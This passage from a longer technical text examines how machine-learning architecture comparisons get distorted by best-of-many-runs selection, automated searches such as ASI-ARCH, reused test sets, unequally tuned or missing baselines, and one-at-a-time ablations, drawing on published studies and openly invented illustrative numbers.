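They measured ρ by training an image classifier (a ResNet) 74 times and a reading-comprehension network, the AS Reader, 370 times with fixed hyperparameters. The correlations were only 0.10 and 0.18. At 0.18, the best of ten runs would exceed the mean test score by about 0.08 points if σ is 0.3, which is negligible. When they gave the AS Reader random hyperparameters in each of 197 runs, the correlation rose to 0.83. The best test score also increased with the number of tries, from 61.3% for one run to 63.3% for the best of five and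 63.5% for the best of twenty. Much of that increase is probably genuine, since some settings are better than others, but it makes a comparison misleading when the rival had fewer tries.

### Reporting an expected best

Bajgar and colleagues object to "best single model" scores because they depend on how many runs a team can do, so comparing two such scores partly compares the teams' computing resources. They also argue that "best possible performance" has no clear meaning, because with enough runs a slightly higher score is always possible. Finally, the claim that some copy of a network once reached some score can't be refuted, because it remains true even if ten other groups train the architecture and all get much worse results.

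They don't recommend switching to the mean in every case. A company that trains several copies and deploys the best has good reason to care about the best. Their proposal is to fix the number of tries, n, and report the expected test score of the run with the highest validation score among n. They call this Boo(n), for "best out of n". A team that has trained m copies, with m at least n, ranks them by validation score from worst (j = 1) to best (j = m) and takes a weighted average of their test scores. Run j gets the weight

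(j/m)^n − ((j − 1)/m)^n

With ten runs and n = 5, the best run on validation gets 41% of the weight, the second 26% and the third 16%, while the bottom five share 3%. Training fifty copies makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise without systematically raising it. The AS Reader experiments used n = 5 because one run took about two hours on a single graphics processor, so anyone could repeat five overnight.

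The strongest practical objection is that training so many copies takes a lot of compute. They reply that they are mainly criticising projects that already have the compute for many runs and use them "to produce better-looking results", not projects that can barely manage one. They concede a more serious limit. The method assumes that the runs are independent, as with random seeds or randomly drawn hyperparameters. It doesn't cover a search in which each trial depends on earlier results, which is how most people and most search programs work.

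### A correction for adaptive search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study that kind of search applied to prompts. A search program writes instructions for a fixed language model, tests them on benchmark questions, refines the better ones, and returns the winner. They distinguish the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect on new questions after running the whole search and using the prompt it returns. The two are the same if there is no search, and the gap between them grows as the search reuses questions.

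The SIREN protocol starts after the search ends. Researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates, then take questions the search never used and split them randomly in half. They use one half to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted result. They repeat this ten times and average the scores. Resampling then gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from selection.

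The experiments covered 11 open-weight language models, mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, two search methods and four search budgets. The best score on the full set of new questions was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a reference value, depending on subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

These figures exaggerate the winner's curse. The reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting rule, which barely favors the better candidates in these experiments. If one of two shortlisted prompts scores 35% and the other 25%, the rule gives them weights of about 52% and 48%. Part of the winner's excess over the reference is therefore a real advantage of the better prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the gap can reflect both estimation error and a difference between reporting rules. The same results include a cleaner comparison,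 a method that picked the top prompt on one half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged ten such splits. The plain best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations of subject and search method. The true inflation is probably a little smaller, since choosing on half the questions leads to slightly worse choices.

An architecture search could also freeze its shortlist before using the reserved questions, but it would still have to retrain the finalists. Every prompt in these experiments ran on the same trained weights, so the correction accounts for luck in the questions but not in training.

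### ASI-ARCH and its 1,773 candidates

Automated searches make k very large, although they do at least record it. The best-known example for architectures is ASI-ARCH. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, July 2025, later revised) describes the system, and its title compares the result to AlphaGo's 2016 victory over one of the world's best Go players. The search looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention in a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces those comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear attention architecture.

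In each round, the search program randomly picked one of the ten best architectures found so far. A language model then modified that architecture's code, and the system trained the new version. The score combined the improvements in loss and on benchmarks with a grade from another language model. The revised paper reports the following stages after the 1,773 candidates.

| Stage | Architectures |
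|---|---|
| Candidates tried at small size | 1,773 |
| Beat DeltaNet in the first filter | 1,350 |
| Retested at larger size | about 150 |
| Called state of the art | 105 |
| Trained with 1.3 billion weights | 5 |

The first version gave the same first two numbers, but it had about 400 architectures in the retest, 106 winners, and five finalists trained with 340 million weights. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a search with the same 1,773 rounds, explains that the 105 are the architectures that beat DeltaNet in the retest. "State of the art" here therefore means scoring above DeltaNet after a short training run.

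If all 1,773 candidates had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about 3.4 standard deviations above their average. The first filter was also noisy. According to the first version, the small models had about 20 million weights and answered 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Averaging over these 3,500 questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points. DeltaNet scored 36.23% and Gated DeltaNet, a stronger relative, scored 36.60%, a difference of 13 questions.

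Among the winners listed in the first version, an architecture's score in the small test, at 20 million weights, has almost no correlation with its score in the retest at 340 million. HyenaMAFR led Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at the smaller size and 1.3 at the larger, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead grew from 0.4 points to 2.5. The list contains only architectures that did well enough to survive, which in itself weakens the correlation, so the small test may have been useful for removing bad designs, though it was of little use for ranking good ones.

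The paper also presents what it calls the first scaling law for scientific discovery, a straight-line relation between computing hours and the number of winning architectures found. A steady rate of real discoveries would produce such a line, but so would a steady rate of candidates that beat the baseline by luck.

#### What the five finalists gained

The final stage provides the best evidence for the search. The five architectures started again from new random weights, so luck in the earlier training runs could not carry over. At 1.3 billion weights, they beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 points on six benchmarks not used in it.

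The winner's curse predicts some shrinkage, because the search favored designs that happened to suit its own benchmarks. The new benchmarks may also respond less to this kind of change. Either way, a gain of 0.29 points is small. One of the six new benchmarks is QA4MRE, a reading-comprehension test. Its neighboring scores in the results differ by 0.83 points, which is what one question is worth in a test of 120. In a plain average over six benchmarks, one QA4MRE question adds 0.14 points, so two more correct answers would raise the average by about as much as the whole gain. The gain may not have come from QA4MRE, but it is too small to distinguish from the effect of a few questions.

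Luck in the final training runs also affects the results. Neither the main text nor the appendix on the experiments reports repeated training with different seeds, and Allen-Zhu found that changing the seed or the data order could shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% at this size. Averaging over several benchmarks and five architectures reduces the noise in the winners' scores but not in the baseline, because all five gains are measured from the same DeltaNet score. If σ is the standard deviation of an average score between runs, the mean of five new architectures minus one baseline run has a standard deviation of σ × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1σ. Repeating the baseline run would reduce this noise far more than adding a sixth architecture.

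The first version shows how much a single baseline run can affect the reported lead. Its five finalists led DeltaNet by 1.8 points on average over eight accuracy scores. More than half of that lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which DeltaNet scored 52.2% and Gated DeltaNet 60.1%. DeltaNet may be poor at BoolQ, or that one training run may have scored low by chance. The average lead was 1.0 points over Gated DeltaNet and 0.5 over Mamba2, a third existing architecture.

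The appendix gives one training recipe for all the architectures and describes no separate tuning of the baselines. A shared recipe is usual, but it may suit some architectures better than others.

Liu, Nan and colleagues have replies to several of these points. They designed the search in two stages on the principle that a truly better architecture should keep its advantage in different settings, and the revised paper tests this on new benchmarks and larger models. The five finalists kept a positive average gain in both. They were not simply the five designs with the highest retest scores, a choice that would have invited the winner's curse again. In the first version, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the highest retest score of any design discussed here but was not a finalist, while the finalist ContentSharpRouter was about average for the list. *ASI-Evolve* describes the five as "representative".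 The revised appendix also reports repeated searches, which help show whether the system can find promising designs again, but not whether a particular design keeps its lead when someone else trains it.

The evidence makes it plausible that the search finds architectures somewhat better than DeltaNet. It doesn't support a count of 105 state-of-the-art architectures, because most of them qualified through one short retest against a baseline with no reported repeats.

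### A search with 63 candidates

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller search in the same field. Sixteen AI agents with different scientific backgrounds proposed changes to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer relative of DeltaNet, and trained 63 candidates with 150 million weights each. The researchers selected the candidate with the highest combined score, named it Context-First DeltaNet, and then tested it more fully. The table gives its lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 in percentage points.

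| Test | During the search | Full evaluation, 150 million weights | Full evaluation, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a long text | +21.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Commonsense questions | +0.15 | −0.3 | +1.9 |

The winner's curse explains only part of the fall from 21 points to 4. To save time, the search replaced the full retrieval test with a substitute that gave the model the words before each part of the answer and checked whether it would continue correctly. In the full test, the model had to write the answer itself. A search can find an architecture that does very well on a substitute but much less well on the full test, and only the second evaluation revealed the difference.

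The commonsense result moved in the opposite direction. The new architecture's gain was too small to mean anything during the search, then became a small loss, and finally a clear lead in new, larger models. Part of that lead came from a weak result for Gated DeltaNet-2, which beat both older architectures at 150 million weights but scored below them at 1.3 billion. At the larger size, the new architecture was 0.6 points ahead of the better of the two older architectures. It also ranked first in every category at that size, which is better evidence than its first place in the search because the researchers chose it before they trained the larger model.

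In an ablation on the team of agents, the best combined score fell from 1.04 to 0.54 without the scientific backgrounds, to 0.56 without the agents' private memories, and to 0.76 with a fixed rotation instead of extra turns for successful agents. Each of these scores is the maximum from one search, so each partly reflects luck. The searches had similar numbers of candidates (63 to 68), which removes one source of bias, but only repeated searches could show how much the best score varies from one to the next.

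### Whether reusing a test set does much harm

The studies mentioned earlier found that choosing on the test set did little harm on ImageNet, even though thousands of researchers have compared their models on the same images and built on the designs that scored best. This is surprising, because the harm should be greatest on benchmarks that a whole field shares.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested whether reusing the same test images had led researchers to fit their designs to them. They collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing trained models on them. Accuracy fell for every model, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models stayed much the same. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old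 test images, the newest models should have lost the most, since those images had been reused the most by the time they were developed. Instead, newer models tended to lose less, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly. They see their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking uses a hidden part. The study found little evidence that entrants had substantially overfitted the visible part.

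One likely reason is that competing models tend to get the same images wrong. An unusually easy test set then raises all their scores together, which doesn't change their ranking. If the noise in any two scores has correlation r, the inflation of the best of k scores drops from σ × c(k) to σ × √(1 − r) × c(k), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

This is good evidence that long-term progress on ImageNet was real, and that a benchmark shouldn't be dismissed only because it is old. It doesn't rule out luck in training. Recht and colleagues tested trained models on new images without retraining them, so a model that had benefited from a lucky random seed would have kept most of its advantage. Their models also spanned years of progress and a wide range of accuracies. The overall ranking can hold up well across such a range even when models a few tenths of a point apart swap places, and a new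 architecture usually claims a lead of about that size over its nearest rival.

When a search chooses designs by their test scores, luck can inflate the winner's score much more if the test is small. The ImageNet set that researchers usually report on has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On a test of 120 questions, such as QA4MRE in the ASI-ARCH results, the standard error can reach 4.6 points.

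## Weak, untuned or missing baselines

More seeds and a fresh test set reduce the role of luck in a comparison, but they can't remove an advantage that one architecture has in every run, such as a larger tuning budget. A new architecture has a similar advantage if researchers train it with a modern recipe and the baseline with an old one. Copying the baseline's score from a paper that barely tuned it, or leaving the strongest baseline out of the table, also favors the new architecture.

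Researchers tune a new design for months as they develop it, and tune the baseline in whatever time is left. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call this extra tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

### Expected validation performance

Because the best score in a search rises with the number of trials, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers report the score as a function of the budget. Expected validation performance is the average validation score of the best model when a team trains n models with randomly drawn hyperparameters and keeps the best one:

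EVP(n) = E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)]

where V₁ to Vₙ are the validation scores of the n models. The curve costs no extra training. A team that has already run N random trials can estimate every point up to n = N from the scores it has:

estimate of EVP(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N trials that scored v or lower. The bracket is the probability that v is the best of n draws from those trials. At n = 1 the estimate equals the average score of all trials, and for any n it never exceeds the highest score observed. Boo(n) uses the same weights and also assumes independent trials, but Bajgar and colleagues apply the weights to test scores at one fixed n.

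*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares several ways to estimate the curve. An unbiased estimator ranked the worse model first more often than biased ones did, because its estimates varied more.

The winner can depend on the tuning budget, because two models' curves can cross. Suppose random settings give the older rival an average score of 76.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, while Braid, which is more sensitive to its settings, averages 75.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula for the best of k trials gives these curves.

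| Trials for each architecture | Older rival | Braid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.70 | 75.50 |
| 5 | 77.40 | 76.90 |
| 10 | 77.62 | 77.35 |
| 20 | 77.82 | 77.74 |
| 50 | 78.05 | 78.20 |
| 100 | 78.20 | 78.51 |

A team that gives Braid 50 tuning trials and the older model 5 will report 78.2 against 77.4, as in the invented results table. With 50 trials each, Braid's lead shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.15. With fewer than about 27 trials each, the older model scores higher. Most of the spread in scores in this example comes from real differences between settings rather than from luck.

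Card and colleagues found such a crossing in a test that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to ten trials, and the convolutional network was ahead after that. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the convolutional network. Measuring the budget in time would favour logistic regression further, since each of its trials took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while each trial of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

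The same method gives a rough estimate of how much tuning went into a published score. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared its new model, DGEM, with three baselines. Card and colleagues calculated that the simplest baseline needs 2 random trials for its expected score to match the published one, while DGEM needs 20. With a large tuning budget, all four models did substantially better than their published scores, and which model led depended on the size of the budget. These estimates depend on the ranges from which the researchers drew the settings, which they had to choose themselves because the original paper gave none.

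Few readers could do this calculation from the papers alone. In a random sample of fifty papers from EMNLP 2018, a major language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

### Tuned LSTMs against newer language models

The LSTM, a recurrent network design from 1997, reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2017, several newer recurrent designs had beaten it on language-modelling benchmarks. Melis and colleagues retested it against two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates.

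They gave each architecture the same limits on the number of weights and tuned them all with the same automatic tuner. It adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull towards small weights), several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off signals during training), and the share of weights used to represent words. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives test perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. The earlier scores come from models with 24 to 28 million weights, and the tuned scores come from models with 24 million.

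| Architecture | Earlier published score | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by about 11 points, the RHN by 3 and NAS by 4, which suggests that the newer designs had originally received more tuning. On Wikitext-2, a larger collection, the LSTM scored best at 65.9, followed by NAS at 69.8 and the RHN at 75.6. Retraining with new seeds shifted scores by about half a point, and the researchers treat a gap of one point as reliable. On the third benchmark, Enwik8, the LSTM and the RHN tied and NAS was slightly behind, though training ran for only about a tenth as long as in the original RHN work. The newer designs, which had been reported as better than the LSTM, therefore did worse on two benchmarks and no better on the third.

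The re-test was also uneven, because Melis and colleagues trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth each of the RHN and NAS, which gave the LSTM three chances to score well. On the Penn Treebank, the one-layer LSTM (59.5) and NAS (59.7) were effectively tied. On Wikitext-2, even the weakest LSTM of the same size (67.6) beat both rivals. Melis and colleagues concede that their setup might favour LSTMs, but they consider unequal tuning in the original work the more likely explanation.

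Melis and colleagues also measured how much worse a model does with settings tuned on another dataset. Earlier papers had trained models on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, it scored 76.3, against 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gap between the best LSTM and the RHN.

*Running Fast, Standing Still*, a news summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar result for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images. In a 2018 study, the original version performed as well as newer ones when researchers used more compute to search for its hyperparameters.

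### One ResNet, several recipes

Recipes improve over the years, and an old architecture doesn't get the benefit unless someone trains it again. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, describe a benchmark score as

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the noise, which includes the effect of picking the best of many runs. They held A fixed and changed T. Their architecture was ResNet-50, a residual network from 2015 that many papers still used as a baseline. The table lists some of the recipes they compared, with ImageNet accuracy in percent. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

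| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75.3 |
| Standard version in the PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1 |
| Recipe developed for DeiT, a vision transformer | 300 | 78.4 |
| New short recipe | 100 | 78.1 |
| New long recipe | 600 | 80.4 |

The long recipe adds 5.1 points without changing the architecture. It blends training images, uses a different loss and optimizer, and trains for more epochs. Longer training explains only part of the gain, since the short recipe gained 2.8 points over the original with about the same number of epochs and smaller training images. Variation between random seeds is also too small to explain the gain, as one of the new recipes had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across 100 seeds.

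*ResNet strikes back* (2021) retrained the original ResNet-50 architecture with a modern recipe and reached 80.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Earlier papers had reported anything from 75.2% to 79.5% for ResNet-50, so a new architecture that reached 78% could have appeared almost 3 points ahead or 1.5 points behind, depending on which paper supplied the baseline. Against the new score, any lead of less than 5.1 points over the original ResNet-50 result of 75.3% disappears, and larger leads shrink. The newer architectures might also improve with a better recipe, so the experiment doesn't establish that ResNet-50 is their equal.

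Training every architecture with the new recipe wouldn't ensure a fair comparison, because, as Wightman and colleagues point out, a shared recipe can unintentionally favour one architecture. They found that a vision transformer, ViT-B, did better with their 300-epoch recipe than with the 600-epoch recipe that worked best for ResNet-50. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper network, rose from 81.8% to 82.4% when they strengthened the measures against memorization. Ideally, they say, each architecture would be trained with its own best recipe, but finding those recipes would take too much compute.

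### Transformer modifications in shared code

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) deliberately used the shared-recipe approach. They re-implemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained each with the same hyperparameters, except for two variants that needed a different optimizer. Their baseline had 223 million weights and already included two small improvements that most people had adopted since the original transformer. They first trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained every variant from scratch on translation.

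Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. After the full first phase, the baseline's loss was 1.838. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated architecture search, had a worse loss of 1.863. SwiGLU, a change to the simple nonlinear function inside each layer, reached 1.789 and also improved the results on all the later tasks. Most of the changes that helped were small like this one, added weights or slowed the model down, or had been developed by their inventors in the same codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for mistakes, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

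One objection is that fixed settings put the modified architectures at a disadvantage. Fedus and colleagues reply that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, at least a few modifications should have happened to suit the settings. The second argument is weak because the settings came from T5, an existing project built on the ordinary transformer, so they were already known to suit the baseline.

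The researchers tested the objection on one case, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, its loss after a short run was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. They then tried 25 configurations. Two improved on the first result, and the better one reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline. These two configurations also used 2 repetitions instead of 16 and a slightly larger model, so they partly changed the architecture.

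Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion weights, again using one recipe for all. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 language benchmarks, and the baseline's average varied by about 0.2 points between seeds. After a correction for testing 19 modifications at once, two were significantly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Five were significantly worse, and twelve did not differ significantly from it.

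This is good evidence that most of these changes don't help when added to a standard recipe, but weaker evidence about what each could do with its own recipe. HybridNorm, one of the two winners, failed to train with any of the three seeds at 3 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a retuned recipe might have stabilized it. The shared code also didn't support part of the original design of HyperConnections, which passes information between layers through several channels, and their version without that part scored 2 points below the baseline. They didn't tune each method separately because, they argue, that would bring back the unequal tuning they wanted to remove.

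### The Long-Range Graph Benchmark

A weak baseline can spread through a field when later papers copy its score. The Long-Range Graph Benchmark, released in 2022, contains five datasets meant to require information from distant parts of a graph. The paper introducing it reported that graph transformers clearly beat message-passing networks. That result would be expected if distance mattered, because attention connects every pair of nodes directly. Later papers on graph transformers often copied their message-passing baseline scores from that paper.

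In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retrained three message-passing networks and one graph transformer, GPS, after a basic hyperparameter search for each, within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 weights. The table compares GPS with the best of the three message-passing networks. Scores are percentages, except on the second dataset, where the score is an error and lower is better.

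| Dataset | Message passing, published | GPS, published | Message passing, retuned | GPS, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 60.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Peptides-struct (error) | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP | 28.7 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 44.4 |
| COCO-SP | 26.4 | 34.1 | 29.2 | 38.8 |

The gap vanished on the two peptide datasets, where the task is to predict properties of small molecules, and the message-passing networks scored slightly higher. Much of the change came from the network's last step, which turns its internal signals into a prediction. The original setup used a single linear layer for this step, and replacing it with two layers closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct. GPS hardly benefited, probably because its other layers could already do that work.

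The transformer kept its lead on the other two datasets in the table, which come from images. The lead shrank from 8.8 points to 5.6 on PascalVOC-SP and grew from 7.7 to 9.6 on COCO-SP. Both kinds of network improved greatly because Tönshoff and colleagues rescaled the input features to comparable ranges, a routine step that almost every earlier paper on the benchmark had skipped.

The task in the fifth dataset, PCQM-Contact, is to predict which atoms in a molecule are close together in space. For each atom, the network ranks candidate partners and is scored on how high it ranks a true one. The benchmark's definition removes an atom's other true partners from the list first, so that they don't count as errors, but its code left them in. Correcting this raised scores by about 3 points without changing the predictions. After tuning, the small published lead of GPS disappeared under both versions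 of the score. It came back when the researchers also stopped counting an atom as a candidate partner for itself.

Tönshoff and colleagues conclude that either some of the tasks don't need long-range information or transformers aren't inherently better at using it. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a formal measure of range to help determine how much such tasks depend on distant nodes.

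### Rivals that never enter the table

Tuning every model in the table doesn't help if the strongest baseline is missing. Long-term forecasting, such as predicting electricity use or road traffic, became a popular application for transformers around 2020, and each new design beat the previous ones. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2022) added a one-layer linear model that earlier comparisons had left out. Like the transformers, it predicts all future values at once from past ones, and it outperformed them on nine datasets, often by a large margin. The non-transformer models in the earlier comparisons had predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated. The result applies to the transformers of that time on those datasets, and doesn't rule out a better transformer.

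Sometimes the missing baseline is an older model. According to *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a review of information-retrieval research found that researchers had compared recent models with weak baselines, and that on one standard collection the recent models didn't outscore a model from 2009.

The missing baseline may also be an older model with better inputs, which could beat a new architecture that leads the benchmark. Benchmarks for tabular data, such as customer records, compare many kinds of model but leave out feature engineering, the practice of computing useful new columns from existing ones. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) automates a simple version, which adds columns such as the ratio of two numbers. It was tested on the TabArena benchmark, where each of 25 models had been tuned over 200 configurations. On some datasets, existing models with the added columns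 beat the best previous score of all 25.

### RelArena-α and the 450-point fall

The problem persists in 2026. Relational learning makes predictions from databases of linked tables, such as whether a customer in a shop's records will stop buying. The usual baseline is GraphSAGE, a message-passing network. Two newer architectures, RelGNN and the graph transformer RelGT, were reported to outperform it, but they were tuned for individual tasks and compared with published scores from untuned GraphSAGE models.

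Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, built RelArena-α to retrain such models under one procedure. For each of 21 tasks, a program tries several settings, picks the best on validation data, retrains the model and scores it on the test data. The team then summarizes the results as Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Each task counts as a match between every pair of methods, and the ratings are the numbers that best explain who won. The probability that method A beats method B is

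P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 400 points means a win on about 91% of tasks. RelArena-α gives a rating of 1000 to a method that always predicts the same value. The researchers rated the published scores and their own reruns on one common scale.

| Method | Rating from self-reported scores | Rating from the rerun | Change |
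|---|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 | −446 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 | −201 |
| GraphSAGE | 1691 | 1714 | +23 |

In the self-reported scores, RelGNN's rating lead over GraphSAGE corresponds to winning on about 81% of tasks. In the rerun, GraphSAGE beat RelGNN on 16 of the 21 tasks. RelGT also fell behind GraphSAGE, but the order of those two is unclear because each rating is uncertain by roughly 100 points and every method ran with a single seed.

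Hayler and colleagues warn against reading the falls as a measure of quality. They set the number of tuning trials so that the methods would use roughly similar amounts of compute, which gave GraphSAGE 4, RelGT 9 and RelGNN 10. RelGNN's released settings vary in nine hyperparameters, whose values can be combined in more than 25,000 ways, so ten trials may be far too few to find good settings. The rerun supports this suspicion, since tuning beat RelGNN's default settings on 15 of the 21 tasks, more than for any other method. The team also had to re-implement RelGNN's training code, which its developers hadn't released, and may have missed something.

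Neither explanation fits RelGT as well. The team closely followed RelGT's published tuning procedure and code, and can't say why its rating fell. Some of the difference may come from a change in the data. In early 2026 the benchmark's maintainers fixed a task that had leaked information about the future, and the scores of affected methods on that task dropped by two to six points.

The team's comparison includes its own model, TabPFN-Rel, which ranks first among the models that followed the standard tuning procedure. Most of the team works at Prior Labs, the company behind the model. They declare the conflict of interest and have published the benchmark and their model code for others to check. The size of the tuning budget still matters to their result, because TabPFN-Rel searches only three values of a single hyperparameter and so loses nothing under a small budget. On the common scale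 it has a rating of 1851, which is above RelGNN's rerun and below RelGNN's self-reported score. Jure Leskovec, a co-author of both RelGNN and RelGT, advised the project but did not help design or implement the benchmark.

The same researchers found other faults in the field's baselines. In a newer version of the benchmark, one baseline received only missing values at test time and scored 50%, the same as guessing. Copied scores can also come from tests that gave methods different data. Most methods see the database only up to a fixed date, but a few also use records added later, up to the moment of each prediction. On a database of Formula One results, the later records add more than ten points on two tasks. The researchers say that copying baseline scores is common practice and that they did it themselves in a recent publication.

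### Whether equal budgets are fair

Card and colleagues argue that giving every architecture the same number of trials does not necessarily make a comparison fair. In their example, logistic regression and a convolutional network have different hyperparameters with different ranges, so ten trials don't explore the same share of each model's search space. People have also learned over the years which settings suit popular models. That experience narrows the search before it starts, and it can't be counted in the tuning budget.

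Models with many hyperparameters need more tuning trials. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compares versions of the same optimizers that have few or many adjustable settings. On classification tasks, the versions with few settings did better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. With larger budgets, the versions with many settings overtook them on some tasks. Trials also differ in run time. On one RelArena-α task, RelGT needed more than 40 hours for nine configurations, while a tuned LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, finished in under 30 seconds.

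These objections are sound, but they don't justify giving one architecture fifty tuning trials and another five. A fair budget depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who plans to adapt an architecture to new data with about ten trials should compare scores at ten trials, or at equal computing time if one model is much slower. A researcher who wants to know what each architecture can achieve should tune until the scores stop improving, as Melis and colleagues tried to do. An engineer who wants to swap one part of a working system is better off with fixed settings, as used by Fedus and colleagues. A complex model that loses at ten trials may win at a thousand, and a team can report both results by plotting each model's best score against the number of trials.

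A fair comparison also requires choosing every model's hyperparameters by the same rule. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list well-known language and vision projects that tuned their models on the same data they used for the final score. A team that tunes its own model on separate validation data but copies one of these scores as a baseline puts its model at a disadvantage. The researchers trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 random settings per search and 30 repetitions. All 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark scored higher with tuning on the test set, but the rankings stayed essentially the same when every model had this advantage. The researchers don't recommend the practice, but they ask people who do it to say so.

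Unequal tuning budgets are sometimes informative. Card and colleagues note that if a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner won't change the conclusion. If the model with the large budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. If Braid won with 5 trials against a rival with 50, the result would be convincing. On the invented curves, Braid would lose that comparison by more than a point, but it overtakes the rival when both have 50 trials, so the loss wouldn't show that Braid is worse.

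## Why removing one part at a time can credit the wrong component

Even if Braid beats a well-tuned rival over many seeds, its inventors still have to show that the gate is responsible. Their evidence is the ablation table, where accuracy dropped by 1.1 points without the gate and by 0.6 without the second path. The 1.1 points estimate only the gate's effect in a network that already has the second path and runs with settings that the team tuned for the full system. The effect could be larger or smaller in another network or with other settings.

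Let f be the average score of a version over many training runs. In a system with two parts, A and B, removing A from the full system measures

removal effect of A = f(A and B) − f(B only)

and adding A to the baseline measures

addition effect of A = f(A only) − f(neither)

These are equal only if A is worth the same with and without B. Otherwise the two parts interact.

### Redundant and complementary parts

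The table gives invented average scores for two pairs of parts.

| Version | Redundant parts | Complementary parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 |
| A only | 73 | 70 |
| B only | 73 | 70 |
| Both | 74 | 74 |

Redundant parts, such as two safeguards against memorizing the training data, do much the same job, so the second adds little once the first is there. Complementary parts, such as a memory and the mechanism that reads it, work only together.

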